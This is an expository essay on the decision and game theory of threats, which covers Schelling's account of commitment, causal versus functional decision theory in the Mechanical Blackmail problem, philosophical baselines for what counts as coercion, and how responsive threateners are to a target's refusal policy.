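# Refusing Threats from Adversaries Who Would Threaten Anyway

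## Commitments, threats and the argument for refusing

A threat is a demand coupled with a warning of harm if the target refuses. Kidnappers and blackmailers make threats, and so do unions before a strike and states before a war. Decision theory (the study of how an agent should choose) and game theory (the study of choices that depend on one another) both deal with threats. The basic case has two parties, a threatener and a target. The target either capitulates by meeting the demand or refuses and risks the harm.

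The most familiar advice to targets of threats is to refuse, and to make this known in advance. A refusal policy is a standing disposition to refuse that others can see or predict. The argument for such a policy is that it deters threats, because threateners want concessions and so leave alone a target who won't give in. The strength of this argument depends on what threateners stand to lose, a question the American economist Thomas Schelling worked out in the 1950s.

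### Why a threat needs a commitment

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, distinguishes two kinds of statement that ordinary speech conflates. A shop that says it will cut its prices if its rival does is only reporting its own incentives, since it will want to follow once the rival has moved. But a driver who threatens to ram any car that won't give way is promising something he has no wish to do, before or after the other car refuses. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, keeps the word "threat" for the second kind and suggests "warning" for the first. For example, telling a trespasser that one will call the police is usually a warning, while telling him that one will shoot is usually a threat.

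The execution cost is what the threatener loses by carrying out the threat. It is about as high as it can be in Schelling's example of a man who knocks at a door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10. Schelling remarks that the man is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot.

Most householders would not believe him, because once the target has refused, the threat has already failed. Carrying it out won't bring in the money and will leave the threatener worse off than walking away. A target who can work this out has no reason to pay, and a threatener who foresees this has no reason to make the threat.

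Schelling's answer is that the threatener can commit itself in advance, so that backing down becomes impossible, or at least worse for it than going ahead. It can stake its reputation, sign a contract with a third party, or hand the matter to an agent who earns a fee for carrying out the threat and bears none of the damage. A driver can speed up until he is unable to stop, which leaves the other driver with what accident law calls the "last clear chance" to avoid the crash. In the later book, Schelling also treats a commitment as a penalty that the threatener attaches to its own retreat, which has to exceed what it would gain by retreating. If the penalty were smaller, the threatener would still retreat and would suffer the penalty as well. The target can see this too, so the threatener won't bother with a smaller penalty.

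One of Schelling's small games illustrates the mechanism with numbers. The target moves first and has two options. If it takes the first, the threatener chooses between a payoff of 1, which leaves the target with 2, and a payoff of 0, which leaves the target with 0 too. The target's second option gives it 1. Without a commitment, the threatener would take the 1, so the target would choose the first option. If the threatener has bound itself to take the 0, the target does better with the second option, which is what the threatener wanted. Schelling then makes the threat much more painful for the threatener to carry out and finds the same result. A target that believes the commitment yields, even if carrying out the threat would hurt the threatener more than the target.

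Targets can also use commitment. Schelling writes that a target can bind itself irrevocably, share the risk with an insurer, make itself unreachable, or be too obstinate to heed a threat. Any of these may persuade a threatener to give up, but the target has to act before the threatener commits, because "it does no good to be incredulous, or out of town," once the messenger has arrived. If the target's obstinacy fails to persuade the threatener, who then commits anyway, both sides lose, and a refusal policy does harm.

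### Three ways of choosing

Schelling's obstinate target commits in advance to refusing. Decision theories differ on whether a target could get the same protection without a prior commitment, simply by refusing when the time comes. Readers need three ideas from decision theory to follow the dispute.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected causal consequences, given what has already happened. The Arbital article *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* illustrates it with an election in which Kang has 50,220 votes and Kodos has 50,833. One more vote for Kang wouldn't change the result, so a CDT agent who supports Kang but would prefer to do something else stays home. It reasons the same way even if thousands of like-minded supporters are making the same calculation, because its vote doesn't cause theirs.

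Functional decision theory (FDT) is the view that one should choose as if setting the output of one's decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts it. An FDT agent considers "which output of their decision function" would lead to the best outcome, while a causal decision theory (CDT) agent considers which physical action would (Levinstein and Soares, 2020, *Cheating Death in Damascus*). FDT is one of a family of theories called logical decision theories.

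The standard example is a prisoner's dilemma against a psychological twin, described in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017). The agent and its twin sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A CDT agent notes that its choice can't affect the twin's and that defecting brings an extra $1,000 whatever the twin does. It defects, the twin defects for the same reason, and each gets $1,000. An FDT agent notes that the twin is reasoning in the same way, so both will make the same choice. It cooperates, the twin does too, and each gets $1,000,000.

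The third idea is updatelessness. An updateless agent chooses the policy that looked best before its present observation, and keeps to it afterwards. Suppose a traveller is dying in the desert, and a driver who is very good at spotting lies offers a lift to the city in exchange for $1,000 on arrival. Nothing will enforce the bargain. A CDT agent wouldn't pay once it was safely in the city, because it would gain nothing by paying. The driver can tell this in advance and leaves it in the desert, a loss that Yudkowsky and Soares put at the equivalent of $1,000,000. An updateless agent chooses its policy from the standpoint of the desert, where being someone who pays is plainly better, so it pays in the city even though it has already had the ride. FDT in the form Yudkowsky and Soares prefer is updateless in this sense. The agent selects a policy, which is a rule from observations to actions,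 and then applies it to what it sees.

Two expressions capture the difference between the first two theories. Both use the "do" operator of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which sets one variable by hand and recalculates whatever depends on it. A CDT agent looks for the act *a* that maximises

E(V | do(Act = *a*), Obs = *x*),

where V is the value of the outcome and *x* is what the agent has observed. It sets its own act, recalculates everything causally downstream, and leaves the rest of the world alone, including any prediction that somebody made yesterday. An FDT agent maximises

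E(V | do(FDT(P, G, *x*) = *a*)).

Functional decision theory evaluates an action by setting the output of the agent's decision procedure and recalculating everything that depends on that output, including any accurate prediction of the agent. The calculation uses the agent's beliefs, P, and a map, G, of what depends on what. Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for drawing this map, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

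### The Mechanical Blackmail

The sharpest version of the case for refusing is a dilemma that Yudkowsky and Soares take from earlier work by Soares and Benja Fallenstein. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both herself and her target. She has written a computer program that will publish it, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each of them. Once the program is running, only a transfer of $1,000 from the target within 24 hours can stop it. The program also sends the target a letter explaining all this. The blackmailer wants the $1,000 but doesn't want to expose herself, and she can predict the target's behavior perfectly, so she starts the program only if she predicts that the target will pay. The question is whether the target should pay after receiving the letter.

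In Schelling's terms, the program is the commitment. Once it is running, the blackmailer can no longer decide the outcome, and the target has the last clear chance to prevent the harm. Carrying out the threat would cost the blackmailer a thousand times the sum she hopes to collect. That would be a reckless gamble for an ordinary criminal, but her prediction of the target's response removes the risk.

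A CDT agent pays. By the time it reads the letter, the program is already running and nothing the agent does can change that, so it can only choose between losing $1,000 and losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer can follow this reasoning too, so she knows a CDT agent is a safe target.

Before the blackmailer makes her prediction, the same agent should pay any price below $1,000 for a contract that binds it to refuse. It expects to lose $1,000 without the contract and nothing with it, because signing would cause her to predict refusal and not run the program. Once the letter has arrived, the agent would turn down the same contract even for free, because signing would then cause it to lose $1,000,000. This is Schelling's point about timing again. Yudkowsky and Soares criticize CDT because its followers would pay to stop following it, and they argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an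 act, it is also rational to predictably act as though one had.

An FDT agent holding the letter refuses because it compares two hypothetical worlds and chooses the output that leads to the better one. In the first, its procedure outputs "pay" on receiving such a letter, so the blackmailer, foreseeing this, starts the program and the agent loses $1,000. In the second, its procedure outputs "refuse", so the blackmailer, foreseeing that, never starts the program and the agent loses nothing.

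This reasoning is peculiar because the agent is considering a world in which the letter never came while holding the letter in its hand. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an agent should allow that it might have observed different things had its choice been different. With a perfect predictor, an agent who would refuse never gets a letter, so the problem doesn't arise. With an imperfect predictor, such an agent can still get one, and the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that avoiding the blackmail is then no longer an option.

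Defenders of CDT and FDT both accept that a reputation for refusing helps against a blackmailer who would be deterred by it. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, reports it as standard lore that some people would be better off irrational. In his first example, nobody tries to blackmail a man because everybody knows he would rather let his secret out than pay. Schwarz thinks that paying is nevertheless the rational act. He adds that a CDT agent could have the same immunity if it had enough pride, or a vengeful streak, so that it truly preferred ruin to giving in. The two sides disagree about whether refusing is rational once the threat has been made. That disagreement hardly matters for a government or company setting its policy in advance, since a CDT agent and an FDT agent would both choose to be refusers.

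### The premise that does the work

The standard deterrence argument for refusing can be stated without the computer program or perfect foresight. Carrying out a threat leaves the threatener worse off, so it makes a threat only if it expects the target to give in. Its expectations match the target's actual policy, so a target whose policy is to refuse receives no threats and never suffers for refusing them.

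The argument for refusing depends almost entirely on the threatener, not on the target's courage or the justice of the demand. In the Mechanical Blackmail, it depends entirely on the condition that the blackmailer starts the program *only if she predicts payment*. Suppose instead that she starts it whatever she predicts, with every other detail unchanged.

| Blackmailer | Agent | Loss if its answer is "pay" | Loss if its answer is "refuse" | Choice |
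|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts the program only if she predicts payment | CDT, letter in hand | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | Pay |
| Starts the program only if she predicts payment | FDT | $1,000 | $0 | Refuse |
| Starts the program regardless | CDT | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | Pay |
| Starts the program regardless | FDT | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | Pay |

The FDT agent now pays. Its theory is the same, but its model of the situation no longer links the output of its decision procedure to the blackmailer's decision, so when it imagines refusing, it imagines the program running anyway. An updateless agent also pays, because even before any letter arrives, a policy of paying costs $1,000 and a policy of refusing costs $1,000,000. The binding contract that the CDT agent wanted to buy would now leave it $999,000 worse off. The decision theories therefore disagree about the first blackmailer but agree about the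 second. FDT recommends refusing when the threat depends on the agent's answer, not as a principle against threats as such.

*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) shows a similar dependence in Newcomb's problem, the puzzle from which much of this literature grew. A predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box only if she has predicted that the agent will leave behind an open box containing $1,000. CDT agents take both boxes. Philosophers still disagree about whether they should, and *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) defends them. The first paper compares CDT with evidential decision theory, whose followers choose the act that would be the best news and so take one box if the predictor is good enough. Which agents earn more depends on how much switching theories would change the probability of a one-box prediction, compared with the ratio of the small prize to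 the large one. If the theory fully determines the prediction, one-boxers receive $1,000,000 and two-boxers only $1,000, but two-boxers earn $1,000 more if the theory has no effect on the prediction. Refusing blackmail has the same structure, with the decision to threaten in place of the prediction.

A threatener that would lose a lot by carrying out its threat has every reason to find out whom it is dealing with. This is why the original premise sounds so natural, and it gives some force to the objection that the second blackmailer is a fiction. It is hard to see why anyone would risk a million dollars for a thousand without caring whether the thousand was likely to come. But not every threatener has so much to lose, and some commit themselves before they know anything about the target. Schelling's own advice for winning at bargaining is to commit first and visibly and leave the other side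 to adjust.

A responsive threatener makes a threat only if it expects the target, or targets of that kind, to give in. An unconditional committer makes its demand, and carries out the harm if refused, whatever it expects the target to do. A policy of refusing deters responsive threateners, but it does not stop unconditional committers from making threats, and it leads them to carry out the harm.

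A policy of refusing responsive threateners and paying unconditional committers has two problems. Both kinds of threatener may make the same demand, and Yudkowsky and Soares leave open how an agent is to discover what depends on its choice, which the target needs to know to tell them apart. A reputation for paying people it can't deter also gives everyone else a motive to become undeterrable. How should a target answer a threat when it can't rule out that the threatener would have come anyway? And can it ever pay such a threatener without creating more of them?

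## When a demand counts as a threat

A target that has decided to refuse threats still has to work out which demands are threats. A tenant who treats "pay the rent or leave" as blackmail and refuses on principle will lose the flat without deterring anyone. Philosophers have argued over where the line falls since Robert Nozick's 1969 essay on coercion. People who discuss decision theory online have run into the same problem when trying to define what a refusal policy should cover.

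Payoffs alone can't show whether a demand is a threat. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on when threats work, gives an example in which Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice can press a button that wipes out everything Bob has but costs her $500, and she says she will press it unless he sends her $1,000. If Bob pays, he has $9,000 and she has $11,000. If he refuses and she presses the button, he has nothing and she has $9,500. Both do better if he pays than if she presses the button, just as a buyer and a seller both do better if a sale goes through.

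The difference lies in a third outcome, in which Alice never approaches Bob and he keeps his $10,000. If a seller never approaches a buyer, the result is the same as if they had failed to agree. Calling Alice's demand a threat requires comparing it with something that didn't happen, which philosophers call the baseline.

Six cases show how much depends on the choice of baseline:

- A landlord evicts a tenant who doesn't pay the rent.
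- A lender repossesses a house when the borrower stops paying the mortgage.
- A field yields less grain than the farmer thinks fair.
- A boulder rolls towards a driver.
- A blackmailer wants money for keeping a secret. He has a newspaper ready to buy it, and he would have sold it if he had never thought of asking the target.
- An extortionist who is an unconditional committer tells a shopkeeper to pay or see his shop burn.

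### The normal course of events

Nozick's essay gives conditions for saying that one person, P, coerces another, Q, into not doing some act, A. In a robbery, A is keeping one's money. A lecture handout on the essay, *Coercion* (2026), reconstructs the conditions roughly as follows:

1. P threatens to bring about some consequence if Q does A, and knows that he is threatening this.
2. The threatened consequence makes A substantially less attractive to Q.
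3. Part of P's reason for deciding on that consequence is that it makes A worse for Q.
4. Q refrains from A.
5. Q refrains at least partly to escape the consequence or to make it less likely.
6. Q knows that P has threatened him.
7. Q would be worse off having done A and met with the consequence.

The seventh condition excludes the case of a man who says he will turn off his hearing aid if his companion says another word. The companion may well stop talking, but continuing wouldn't have harmed the companion.

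If a victim refuses to hand over his wallet and the robber shoots him, the fourth condition oddly implies that the robber hasn't coerced him in Nozick's sense. Kiener, in *Coercion*, an article for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports that most theorists also think coercion has to succeed. On this view, people can threaten but not coerce a target who always refuses, so Nozick's account of threats is more useful for assessing refusal policies than his account of coercion.

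That account compares P's proposal with the "normal or natural or expected course of events." P makes a threat if the consequence he attaches to A would leave Q worse off than A normally would, and an offer if it would leave Q better off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* illustrates this with a robber and a travel salesman. The robber is making a threat because people who keep their money normally go unharmed, while the salesman is making an offer because people who don't pay for a holiday normally don't get one. The encyclopedia also mentions that customers who don't pay their electricity bill lose their power, which is both what people would predict and morally normal. Eviction and repossession for non-payment are normal in the same way, so the landlord and the lender aren't making threats.

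But "expected" can mean either what people predict or what they have a right to. Nozick gives the example of a slave owner who beats his slave every morning for no reason. One day the owner says he will skip the next beating if the slave does a certain thing. This is an offer compared with what the slave can predict, but a threat compared with what morality requires. In such cases, Nozick compares the proposal with whichever course of events the recipient prefers. The slave would prefer not to be beaten at all, so the owner is threatening him.

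Another problem with a purely predictive baseline is that a threatener can shift it by persisting. When the extortionist first demands money from the shopkeeper, a fire isn't the normal result of refusing. After he has collected every month for ten years and set a fire whenever someone refused, it has become the normal result. The demand and the danger haven't changed, but refusing no longer leaves the shopkeeper worse off than he could have predicted, so by this standard the extortionist is no longer making a threat.

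Under Nozick's rule about preferences, the extortionist's demand counts as a threat because the shopkeeper would prefer a street without an extortionist. The philosopher Michael Gorr thought that if preferences decide the cases where the two baselines differ, they should decide the other cases too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an electricity company would then be threatening any customer it proposed to cut off for not paying, since customers would prefer free electricity.

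A second handout in the same series, also called *Coercion* (2026), discusses a different repair, proposed by Harry Frankfurt. He objects that the normal course of events is an unstable baseline. A merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before, yet he is only making them a poorer offer. Frankfurt's "subtraction baseline" is what remains when the proposer's own contribution is removed. The shop would be safe without the extortionist, however long he has been in business, so his demand is always a threat. The lender's demand is harder to classify because the answer depends on how much one subtracts. The borrower would keep the house if only the repossession were removed, but he would never have had it without the loan.

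### What the target has a right to

Alan Wertheimer's book *Coercion* (1987) is the most prominent defence of a moral baseline. In Wertheimer's view, someone makes a threat if he indicates that he will respond to a refusal by making the recipient worse off than the recipient ought to be, usually by violating the recipient's rights. The threat coerces only if it also leaves the recipient no reasonable choice but to give in. For example, a threat to trample someone's flowers doesn't coerce him into killing.

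On this account, the extortionist is still making a threat after ten years. The landlord isn't making one, provided the tenant has no right to stay without paying. Someone who thinks the rent is exploitative, or that everyone has a right to housing, will disagree. Settling that dispute would require a theory of justice, and more information about the landlord's plans wouldn't help.

*Coercion and coercive offers* (2026), a handout on Wertheimer, uses a rescue to show how baselines conflict. A proposes to save B from drowning for $10,000. This is an offer by a statistical test, because B would otherwise drown, but it is a threat by a moral test if A has a duty to save B for free. Wertheimer also describes a "phenomenological" test, based on how the proposal seems to the recipient. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, he accepts that several baselines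 are useful and that the choice between them depends on what is at issue. For a target choosing a refusal policy, the issue is whether refusing would prevent any harm, and the moral baseline wasn't designed for that question.

Whether a threat is wrong needn't depend on the size of the threatened harm either. In *On the Moral Objection to Coercion*, White (2017) compares a supervisor who threatens to fire an employee over late reports with one who threatens to slash the employee's tyres. The employee might much prefer slashed tyres to losing his job. But the supervisor is permitted to fire him and not to damage his car, so only the threat to slash his tyres is wrong.

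Blackmail is the standard difficulty for moral accounts. In an example from *Blackmail and Other Forms of Arm-Twisting* (Katz 1993), Busybody tells Philanderer to pay $10,000 or his wife will hear about his affairs. Busybody could legally tell the wife, announce that he was going to, or ask Philanderer for money without mentioning the affairs, but demanding money for his silence is a crime. Katz says that a threat shrinks what a person is entitled to and an offer enlarges it, so a robber is selling his victim something the victim already owns. But Philanderer doesn't seem to have been entitled to Busybody's silence, so the demand looks like an offer.

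White concludes from such cases that a threat can be wrong even when the threatened act would be permissible. He thinks someone who makes a coercive threat improperly shifts a responsibility onto the target. If Green threatens to beat Brown up unless Brown stays out of Malibu, Brown now has to ensure that Green doesn't assault him, which was Green's responsibility. This account of why the threat is wrong is plausible, but Brown can't learn from it whether Green would have left him alone if she had expected him to defy her.

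Critics also think moral accounts get the order of explanation wrong. David Zimmerman argues in *Coercive Wage Offers* that people object to coercion because it undermines freedom. If only wrongful proposals can coerce, we have to decide whether a proposal is wrong before we can call it coercive. Kiener mentions a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot." The officer's threat is legitimate, but opponents of moral accounts consider it as coercive as a robber's.

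Using a moral baseline to decide what to refuse leads to mistakes in both directions. Nozick's slave owner does the slave a terrible wrong, but if he really does beat the slave every morning, a slave who refuses the proposal on principle gets the beating he would have had anyway. Schelling counts it as a threat when a union says it will call a costly strike unless wages rise by a few cents. By the moral baseline, this is no threat if the union is within its rights, yet an employer known for sitting out strikes might never have received the demand.

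### What the threatener would rather do

Nozick's and Wertheimer's baselines both describe the target's situation, and *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* calls such accounts "coercee-focused." Schelling instead distinguishes threats from warnings by whether the speaker would want to carry out the harm once the target had refused. If he would, he is giving a warning.

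By this test, a landlord who says "pay or leave" is only giving a warning if he can let the flat to someone else next week. If the street is full of empty flats, he might do better to accept half the rent, and he would evict the tenant only to keep his other tenants paying. His demand is then a threat, although the lease and the tenant's rights are the same. Similarly, suppose a struggling borrower could manage reduced payments worth $160,000 to the lender, while the house would sell for $120,000. Repossession would cost the lender $40,000, so a lender that insists on full payment or the house is making a threat. A blackmailer with a newspaper ready to buy the story is giving a warning, because he would want to sell it if the target refused.

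Timing complicates Schelling's test. In a footnote, Schelling considers a threatener who commits himself first and tells the target afterwards. The commitment has already changed his incentives, so the later message is in effect a warning. In a similar case from Katz, Mildred wants Abigail, a rival actress, to miss an audition. She posts a letter to Abigail's husband describing Abigail's affairs, then phones Abigail to say that it will arrive between nine and twelve the next day, the same time as the audition. Abigail stays at home to intercept it. Katz remarks that this seems to be blackmail in substance but only a warning in form. The Mechanical Blackmail has the same form, since the program is already running when the target gets the letter. If we judged only the final message, threateners could turn all their threats into warnings by committing early.

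One way round this is to ask why the threatener made the commitment. Nozick's third condition does so, and the handout on his essay applies it to four employers who announce that they will close if their workers vote for a union:

- An employer who would prefer to stay open, and commits to closing in order to deter the vote, is making a threat.
- So is an employer who doesn't care either way and makes the announcement as a deterrent.
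- An employer who would truly prefer to close, and says so only to inform the workers, is giving a warning.
- The disputed case is an employer who would truly prefer to close but says so in order to influence the vote.

Nozick seems inclined to call the disputed case a warning. He compares it to a teacher telling a lazy student that he is going to fail. The teacher's desire to make the student work explains the announcement but not the failing grade, which he would give for poor work anyway. *Coercion* notes that critics may find this distinction unstable. The legal scholar Einer Elhauge draws a similar line between "contrived threats" and "uncontrived warnings," and uses it to explain court decisions about modified contracts.

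Participants in online discussions of decision theory define a threat in much the same way, as an act that leaves the agent making it worse off than if it had never made the threat, and that the agent undertakes only to change the target's behavior. A lender that repossesses a house to recover its money is pursuing its own interests, so its letter warning of repossession is not a threat under this definition. A borrower who ignores the letter as if it were a threat will lose the house. Some add that an agent still counts as threatening if somebody gave it its preferences in order to extract concessions.

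This definition excludes natural hazards. *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, a post on the forum LessWrong, advises targets who know nothing about the other side's payoffs not to give in. A commenter objected that a driver who sees a boulder rolling towards him knows nothing about its payoffs either, but should still swerve. The same goes for a charging animal that can't model his reasoning. Neither the boulder nor the animal is trying to make him swerve, so neither is a threat. A poor crop isn't a threat either. A farmer who rejects an unfair share of a business deal may get a better one next time, but leaving a poor crop to rot because it is unfair won't make the field yield more.

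In other cases, the test counts as threats some demands that seem reasonable. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. If the second player vows to reject anything below half, he is making a threat, because carrying out the vow would cost him money and he makes it only to influence the proposer. Yet some of those who recommend refusing threats also recommend rejecting unfair splits, at least some of the time. They could say that the second player is defending a fair division, but that requires a standard of fairness, which reintroduces the moral baseline. Criminal law raises a similar problem. Prisons cost money, and states use them partly to change people's behavior. Schelling accordingly includes most of society's threats to prosecute crimes among his examples, and few people would want a refusal policy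 to cover those.

The four tests give these verdicts on the six cases:

| Case | Prediction | Morality | Schelling's test | Cost and purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord | No threat | No threat, if the terms are just | Warning, if eviction pays best | No threat, if eviction pays best |
| Lender | No threat | No threat, if the terms are just | Warning, if repossession pays best | No threat, if repossession pays best |
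| Field | No threat | No threat | No threat | No threat |
| Boulder | No threat | No threat | No threat | No threat |
| Blackmailer with a buyer | Offer of silence | Disputed | Warning | No threat |
| Unconditional committer | Threat, until it becomes routine | Threat, if the harm would violate rights | Threat, if it would otherwise prefer not to do the harm | Depends on why it committed |

### Whether unconditional committers make threats

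An unconditional committer still attaches a condition to the harm, since it will leave the target alone if the target pays. It is unconditional only in that its expectations about the target don't affect its decision to commit. Such an agent can still make a threat under Schelling's definition, which requires that it would prefer not to carry out the harm, leaving its commitment aside. An agent can commit to an act it would rather not perform without studying its target first. But if it would be happy to do the harm when refused, like an extortionist who loves fires, it is giving a warning rather than making a threat.

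Schelling's test and the cost-and-purpose test can give different answers, depending on why someone made a commitment. Suppose a politician wins an election by vowing to end trade with a neighboring country unless it hands over a disputed island. Once in office, she would rather keep trading, but her voters would punish her for backing down. Her vow is a threat by Schelling's test. If she made it purely to win votes, without considering how the neighbor would respond, it is not a threat by the cost-and-purpose test. If she made it to get the island, it is a threat by both tests.

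The neighbor's response now depends on how it defines a threat. If it has resolved to refuse threats in Schelling's sense, it refuses and loses the trade, and its resolve deters nothing because the vow was a response to the voters. If it goes by the purpose of the vow instead, it can weigh the island against the trade. But then it has to know what that purpose was, and a politician who wanted the island all along has good reason to say that her voters made her do it.

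A target could know the purpose of a demand and still respond wrongly. The politician might have wanted the island but made her vow without considering whether the neighbor would give in. Her vow would be a threat by either test, but a reputation for refusing still wouldn't have stopped her. The deterrence argument for refusing depends on whether the threatener would have held back if it had expected a refusal.

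Some participants in the online discussions have suggested a baseline close to this. They compare the demand with what the other party would have done if it hadn't thought the target responded to incentives. A responsive threatener would have done nothing, so its demand makes the target worse off and is a threat. The blackmailer with a buyer would have published, so he is offering to keep quiet for a fee. The target can decide whether silence is worth the price, as with any purchase, provided the blackmailer will keep quiet.

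The extortionist would have committed himself to burning the shops of people who don't pay even if he had thought this shopkeeper incapable of giving in. The fire is therefore part of the same baseline, and his demand amounts to an offer to spare the shop for money. Most people would balk at calling this an offer, and morally they are right, since he has no right to burn anything. But "never give in to threats," with threats defined by this baseline, doesn't require the shopkeeper to refuse. The shopkeeper may have other reasons to refuse, for instance if his money would pay for the next fire or encourage other extortionists to make themselves just as hard to deter.

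## Ways in which a threatener can be unresponsive

The extortionist who would have threatened the shopkeeper anyway still leaves the shop alone if the owner pays. Another criminal might take the money and still burn the shop. Both could be called "unconditional", but a shopkeeper should treat them very differently.

### Two meanings of "unconditional"

Game theorists usually call a move unconditional if a player will make it whatever the other side does. In *Strategic moves and commitment*, Collins gives the example of a driver in a game of chicken who removes his steering wheel and so can only go straight. Threats and promises are conditional moves, because they tie what one player does to what the other does.

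Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer (2007), in *Commitment and Extortion*, show with a small game why a threat needs this tie. The target chooses top or bottom, and the threatener chooses left or right. The payoffs, with the target's first, are:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 3 | 3, 1 |

If the threatener commits to left whatever the target does, the target picks top and the threatener gets 2. If it commits to right whatever the target does, the target picks bottom and the threatener gets 1. But it can also commit to answering top with right and bottom with left. The target then gets 0 from top and 1 from bottom, so it picks bottom, and the threatener gets 3.

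An unconditional committer makes its threat regardless of how the target would respond, but whether it does the harm still depends on whether the target complies. A payment-proof attacker does the harm whatever the target does.

Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, writes that coercive violence must be "avoidable by accommodation." Every threat therefore needs an assurance, spoken or unspoken, that the target can escape the harm by complying. *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to a book on coercion between states, illustrates the lack of such an assurance with the fool in *King Lear*, who complains that he is whipped for speaking the truth, for lying and sometimes for keeping quiet, and so says whatever he likes. Saddam Hussein reasoned similarly in the 1990s, when he told his advisers that Iraq could have sanctions with weapons inspectors or sanctions without them.

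Refusing costs a target something only if paying would have made the harm less likely. The most that a payment can be worth is

(chance of harm after refusing − chance of harm after paying) × size of the harm.

If the shop is worth $200,000 and the extortionist burns it only when its owner refuses, paying $5,000 saves the owner $195,000. If he burns it either way, the payment is wasted. The same is true of paying a ransom when destructive software poses as ransomware but cannot restore the files. If he burns the shops of everyone who refuses and 40% of those who pay, paying still lowers the expected loss from fire by $120,000.

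A target can therefore have good reason to concede without a fully reliable assurance, and *When Do Threats Work?* describes every concession as partly a bet. The Libyan leader Muammar Qaddafi made such a bet in 2003, when he agreed to give up his nuclear program after the United States and Britain had worked hard to reassure him. Eight years later, their air forces helped to overthrow him.

### Responsiveness as a difference of probabilities

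A refusal policy can also save the target something earlier on, by preventing the threat. How much it prevents depends on the threatener's responsiveness, which can be defined as

(chance of a threat if the target is a payer) − (chance of a threat if the target is a refuser).

Both chances are for the same target and differ only in the target's policy. In the original Mechanical Blackmail, the blackmailer always threatens payers and never threatens refusers, so her responsiveness is 1. In the version where she starts the program regardless of the target's policy, her responsiveness is 0.

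Most real adversaries are partly responsive. Suppose a company has a 30% chance of receiving a threat this year if it has a reputation for paying, and a 10% chance if it has a reputation for refusing. Responsiveness is the difference, 0.2. Out of 100 such companies, a refusal policy would prevent threats against 20 and make no difference to the 70 that would never have received one. The other 10 would be threatened anyway and suffer the harm for refusing. If the demand is $100,000 and the harm is $500,000, a company that refuses expects to lose $50,000, compared with $30,000 for one that pays, even though refusing prevents two-thirds of the threats.

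A target can't decide what to do from the difference alone, because it also needs to know how many threats its policy fails to prevent. If the chances were 90% and 70%, responsiveness would still be 0.2, but a refuser would suffer the harm seven times as often as in the first example.

Responsiveness can fall between 0 and 1 for more than one reason. The company might face one gang that picks out payers and another that never checks, or a single gang that checks and often gets it wrong. A blackmailer who guesses a target's policy correctly 80% of the time, and threatens all and only those she takes for payers, will threaten 80% of payers and 20% of refusers. Her responsiveness is therefore 0.6, even though she wants to threaten only payers.

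Responsiveness can even be negative, in that a reputation for refusing can attract threats. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz imagines someone who punishes followers of FDT by giving them worse options than everyone else. An extortionist might likewise single out a well-known refuser and ruin him to warn others.

Responsiveness is harder to measure from records of past attacks than to define. For example, small firms may refuse more often because they have no money, and gangs may ignore them for the same reason. A simple comparison of payers with refusers would then make refusal look more protective than it is.

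### Machines and accidents

Schelling remarks that threatening a collision won't work against an unmanned vehicle. A reputation for never giving way won't work either, because the vehicle has no driver who could have heard of it.

Most machines that carry out threats have somebody behind them, and that person may be responsive. The program in the Mechanical Blackmail problem responds only to a transfer of $1,000, but its owner chose whether to start it. Whether refusing would have helped therefore depends on the owner's decision, not on the program. The answer changes if the program keeps sending demands after its owner has died or gone to prison, because nobody is then deciding anything.

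A program could also start by accident. Suppose its owner deliberately threatens every payer, and a fault starts the program against 1% of the people she had decided to leave alone. Responsiveness is then 0.99. A refusal policy still prevents nearly all the threats, but the few refusers who receive one can't deter the machine, though they could still pay it off. People can also make threats by mistake, as in the philosopher Derek Parfit's case of a threat made in a momentary lapse.

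### Threateners who don't predict

Some threateners are too drunk, angry or ignorant to predict what a target will do. Others could find out but prefer not to. *Factors of extortion scenarios* mentions an argument that being the worse predictor can be an advantage. If the target can predict the threatener but the threatener can't predict the target, the threatener can make a commitment that the target will recognize as real. The target then has to adjust to it, much as it would if the threatener had moved first.

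DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, takes this further when discussing bargaining between advanced AI systems. He argues that committing to a fair demand and rejecting unfair ones isn't always enough to avoid bad deals. It works if the other side chooses its best reply to the commitment. But the agent doesn't choose its own policy as a reply to the other side's, because it doesn't want to be exploited, and the other side may reason the same way. It may expect many agents to comply with a demand that doesn't depend on what they would do. A threatener who ignores the target's policy for this reason is an imitator.

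A commenter objected that an agent might be able to inspect its opponent's source code and see that the opponent would reject a high demand. DiGiovanni replied that the opponent could equally inspect the agent's code, see a commitment to the high demand, and give in. He doesn't expect aggressive demands to be the norm, because they are riskier than fair ones. But he seems right that a refuser can't assume a clever adversary will be responsive. A clever adversary is better able to predict a refusal, but it may not let that prediction affect its demand.

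### Threateners who want the harm

Schelling writes that if an enemy's pain were "our greatest delight," we would go ahead and hurt him. Coercion works only if the threatener wants what the target can do for him more than he wants the target to suffer.

Shavell and Spier (2002), in *Threats Without Binding Commitment*, model a threatener who can't commit either to doing the harm if the target refuses or to holding back if the target pays. If doing the harm would leave him worse off, he can't extract any money, which agrees with Schelling's account of why threats need commitments. If he would benefit from the harm, the target can easily believe that he will do it but has little reason to believe that paying will stop him.

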